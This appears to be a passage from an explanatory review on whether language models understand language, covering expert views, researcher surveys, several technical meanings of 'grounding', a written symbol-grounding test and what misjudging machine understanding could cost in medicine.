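Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, is probably the best-known researcher who says that models understand. In *Why the godfather of AI says skeptics are underestimating AI's abilities*, Buntz (2024) reports that Hinton thinks people and language models understand language in much the same way. In a June 2025 lecture, Hinton repeated that models understand language and added that they can have subjective experience. Nick Frosst, a former student of Hinton's who co-founded the AI company Cohere, called the models "more conscious than a rock and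 less conscious than a tree". The University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton discusses promise and perils of AI at Toronto Tech Week* introduces this exchange as "on the subject of understanding", though both men were talking about consciousness. A year later, Hinton told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, "I believe they're already conscious" (*Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*, 2026).

Emily Bender, who devised the octopus argument with Alexander Koller, debated Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI at the Computer History Museum in 2025, in an event called *The Great Chatbot Debate*. Bender had helped coin the term "stochastic parrot" for language models in 2021. Bubeck was the lead author of a 2023 paper that tested GPT-4 on tasks from mathematics to law and reported "sparks" of general intelligence. *Large Language Models Understanding* (Nissani, 2025) argues that an "inherent ambiguity barrier"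 keeps models with current designs and training from understanding their own dialogues.

The table sorts some of these claims, along with two from earlier sections, by what they rely on.

| Who | Claim | Link to the world | What understanding involves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Models understand language | None mentioned | Handling language much as people do |
| Bubeck | GPT-4 shows sparks of general intelligence | None | Doing well on many kinds of task |
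| Bender | Models learn form, not meaning | Words' relation to things and to speakers' intentions | Grasping what someone wants to communicate |
| Harnad | Models are ungrounded and cheat | Picking things out with one's own senses and actions | Being able to do this, and feeling something |
| Farkaš and colleagues | Models understand only shallowly | Learning through one's own perception and action | Doing what people can do |

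Hinton says that models handle language much as people do, and he could be right even if Harnad is also right that they can't pick out a cup. But the two do disagree about consciousness, since Harnad told GPT-4 that it felt nothing.

### What the surveys asked

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed natural language processing researchers a few months before ChatGPT appeared. It asked whether "some generative model trained only on text" could, with enough data and computing power, "understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". Of those who took a side, 51% agreed, rising to 67% if the model also had access to images and data from sensors and motors. Only 36% agreed that text-only tests could, in principle, measure how well a model understands language.

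The difference between 51% and 67% suggests that some respondents thought understanding needs perception or action. A third didn't agree that even a model with both could understand. We can't tell what any of them meant by understanding, because Michael and colleagues left the word undefined and told respondents to use it as they thought the field should.

The even split also depends on who answered. The 327 respondents were about 5% of those eligible, and researchers in the United States were heavily overrepresented among them. In the United States, 61% agreed with the claim about text-only models, compared with 31% in Europe.

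Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues surveyed 303 researchers from several fields between November 2024 and January 2025 for *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025), asking them to tick which abilities on a list current systems lacked. Only 36% ticked language understanding, which Højer and colleagues describe as a change since 2022. It may be one, but the earlier question was about what some text-only model could ever do, and this one was about existing systems. An unticked box is also weak evidence that a respondent believed current systems had the ability. Only 53% ticked embodiment, which ChatGPT lacks, so many respondents must have left boxes empty for other reasons.

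A survey in *Defining Knowledge* (2024) asked whether language models *know* things, which is a different question from whether they understand. Among philosophers, 54% said no and 11% said yes. Computer scientists were almost evenly divided, with 31% saying no and 34% yes.

### Several kinds of understanding

In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) propose that there may be several "modes of understanding". They say human understanding relies on concepts, which are compact models of what causes what. People can use these to predict, explain and imagine alternatives after seeing very little data. Language models instead learn an enormous number of statistical patterns. Mitchell and Krakauer suggest that this might be a new, nonhuman kind of understanding, with its own strengths and weaknesses.

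A model can score well on a test by using a shortcut. BERT came close to human performance on a test of choosing the statement that fitted an argument, but words such as "not" often indicated the correct answer. When researchers changed the test to remove these clues, BERT did no better than guessing.

Mitchell and Krakauer's proposal avoids treating human understanding as the only possible kind. However, *Understanding Understanding* (2024) points out that they don't define understanding or explain how to evaluate it. Without these, anyone could defend a failed claim of machine understanding by saying that the machine has a different mode of understanding.

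In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) distinguish accounts on which understanding consists in having the right internal model from accounts on which it consists in having the right abilities. Either kind can add a requirement about the system's history, such as contact with the thing it understands, or about its experience. Most talk of grounding in this debate concerns the history requirement, though Chen and colleagues note that people also use the word for links between symbols.

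They illustrate the difference with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls. The first looks up the answer in a table of past measurements and is right 83% of the time. The second calculates distance = ½ × g × time², where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and is right only 76% of the time because the formula ignores air resistance. If understanding is a high score on this test, the first program understands falling better. If the score is only *evidence* of understanding, we can also consider that the second program represents how distance depends on time, and that the first has no answer for a time nobody measured.

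### Three technical uses of "grounding"

Engineers use "grounding" for several useful abilities, and none of them is the same as understanding.

In computer vision, grounding often means finding the part of an image that a phrase describes. Grounding DINO, which Shilong Liu and colleagues released in 2023, takes a picture and a phrase such as "red cup" and draws a box around whatever matches. Tests commonly compare the program's box with one that a person drew, and divide the area the boxes share by the total area they cover. Suppose both boxes are 100 pixels square, but the program's is 20 pixels too far to the right. They share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000, which gives 0.67, above the usual pass mark of 0.5. Passing such tests is evidence of weak grounding, at least for pictures like those in the test. It doesn't show that the program can tell Anna's cup from an identical one, or that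 it could work out anything else about cups.

For chatbots, "grounding" usually means basing an answer on documents. In FACTS Grounding, a test Google DeepMind released in December 2024, a model has to answer a request using only a document of up to 32,000 tokens. Other language models judge whether the document supports the answer. A high score shows that a model keeps to the document, which makes invented facts less likely. But if the document wrongly says that water boils at 100 degrees Celsius on Everest, an answer that repeats the mistake still counts as grounded.

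In the study of conversation, grounding means making sure that both people understand each other well enough to carry on. Herbert Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs watched pairs of people sort abstract figures, with one person describing each figure to the other. At first, one speaker needed a whole sentence to compare a figure to an ice skater with both arms out in front. By the sixth round, "the ice skater" was enough. A chatbot does something similar when it asks, "Do you mean the blue cup or the red one?" The user's answer can settle which cup they mean, even if the chatbot can't see either one.

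The last two uses correspond to what Coelho Mollo and Millière call epistemic and communicative grounding. When a chatbot is advertised as "grounded", the term most likely means that its answers are based on documents, which doesn't show whether its words mean anything to it.

### A written test of symbol grounding

Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, tried to test for grounding with written questions alone. The models had to imagine a "kluben", a completely new object that is warm, soft and elastic and absorbs light. They answered three questions:

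1. What sort of story could they write about it?
2. If it had emotions, what inner traits would show up as its warmth and elasticity?
3. How is its warmth related to its absorption of light, and does this fit their first answer?

A separate task was about the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which facts are relevant to what one is doing. The model guided someone to a library and had to decide which of ten facts to ignore. The ten included mimosa flowers in bloom and a building that might collapse. The model then had to change the route because of a closed path and an extra trip to a museum.

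Oka gave both tasks to 13 models, five times each, without any examples of good answers. GPT-4o graded each answer out of 60, with up to ten points for each of six qualities. For the kluben task, these were accuracy, introspection, creativity, logic, fit to the context and style. Here are some of the average scores:

| Model | Kluben task | Library task |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT o3 | 56.6 | 53.6 |
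| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 54.2 | 44.6 |
| GPT-4o | 53.4 | 47.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 50.2 | 27.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.4 | 41.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 21.2 | 1.8 |
| Phi-1 | 0 | 0 |

Oka concluded that some models are beginning to give substantial answers to both problems. The answers may be substantial as pieces of writing, but there are reasons to distrust the scores even on that. GPT-4o graded its own answers as well as the other models'. Oka hid the models' names, but GPT-4o could still have preferred answers in its own style. No people graded the answers, and Oka acknowledges that someone still needs to check the grades against human judgement.

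Llama 3.2 1B Instruct scored 6, 49, 0, 45 and 6 on single attempts at the kluben task. A link between "warm" and warm things wouldn't vary so much from one attempt to the next. But the low scores partly reflect attempts in which the model gave no answer, and a person who can find any cup in the kitchen would also score zero for handing in a blank page.

More fundamentally, the task doesn't test whether words are linked to anything. Klubens don't exist, so a model can't pick out the right object or the wrong one. The description is like Harnad's definition of a zebra, which teaches a new word only to someone whose other words are already grounded. The test assumes that a model's words "warm" and "soft" are grounded, when we wanted to find out whether they are.

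A high score can still be modest evidence of flexible use. The third question gives the model a chance to infer that an object that absorbs light will tend to warm up, and to detect any contradiction of this in its story. But points for style and creativity could hide a mistake here. It would be fairer to call the task a test of writing consistently about an imaginary object.

### From a working link to understanding

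Reliably connecting the word "cup" with cups doesn't by itself show that a system understands the word, though people often argue that it does. Grounding DINO may put a box around every cup in a photograph, but like Brandom's wand, it doesn't have to draw any conclusions from the label to do this. The argument needs a further premise, such as that understanding a word means being able to recognise what it applies to. People can define "understanding" that way, but then saying that the system understands "cup" only repeats that it reliably connects the word with cups.

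A working link between a word and perception can still count as evidence of understanding, especially if the system also uses the word to reason, as in the test with the cracked cup.

### From no senses to no understanding

The opposite mistake is to argue that a text-only model understands nothing because it has never perceived anything. Mitchell and Krakauer describe sceptics who argue that a model can write the word "tickle" but has never felt one, and that understanding a tickle means connecting the word to a sensation, not to another word.

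The model does lack something here, just as Mary did before she saw red. But it may still be able to work out that a ticklish child will squirm, or that tickling a stranger on a train would be a bad idea. The argument goes from this one lack to the conclusion that the model has no understanding at all. It is valid only with the added premise that *all* understanding depends on the senses, and Chalmers found good support only for the weaker claim that some of it does.

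Rejecting this argument doesn't show that any model understands. The studies of people born blind don't show it either, because those people have other senses.

### What these mistakes could cost in medicine

Sariyar (2025), in *Relevance of Grounding AI for Health Care*, argues that the limits of ungrounded AI are worse in medicine, because medicine demands careful interpretation, ethical sensitivity and attention to context. Sariyar warns against treating language models as "epistemic agents rather than tools", or roughly, as colleagues who know things.

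Suppose a patient tells a hospital's chatbot that a new pill makes her dizzy. The chatbot can base its answer on the drug's leaflet, but the leaflet doesn't show whether she is about to faint. It can also establish what she means by "dizzy" by asking whether the room spins or she feels weak. Neither ability lets it detect that she is pale and holding on to the table. A separate program might correctly draw a box around a shadow on her chest scan but not account for her kidneys being too weak for the usual next test. If the hospital took that box as proof of understanding, it might let the program choose her treatment.

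The opposite mistake, refusing to use the chatbot because it has never felt dizzy, could also hurt her if the chatbot reliably catches dangerous drug combinations. The hospital needs to know how often it catches them, how often it raises false alarms and who is responsible when it is wrong.

Exam results don't settle whether a machine understands. Chen and colleagues discuss the American bar exam, on which GPT-4 has scored in the top 10%. We trust a lawyer who passes partly because we assume they also have relevant experience and can handle new cases, and those assumptions may not hold for a model. The same caution applies to medical exams.

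Psychotherapy is harder, because patients may want more than good advice. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has treated a patient called Alex over many sessions. Another woman, Alex B., is so similar that sessions with her would have left the system in the same state, but it has never treated her. If we say that it understands Alex and not Alex B., we are relying on its history, as we did when we said that "cup-22" named Anna's cup and not the identical one. Alex may also care whether the system feels anything for her. Chen and colleagues cite a finding that people value a machine's empathy less once they know it is artificial. A trial could show that the AI therapist reduces her anxiety, but not whether it feels anything for her.
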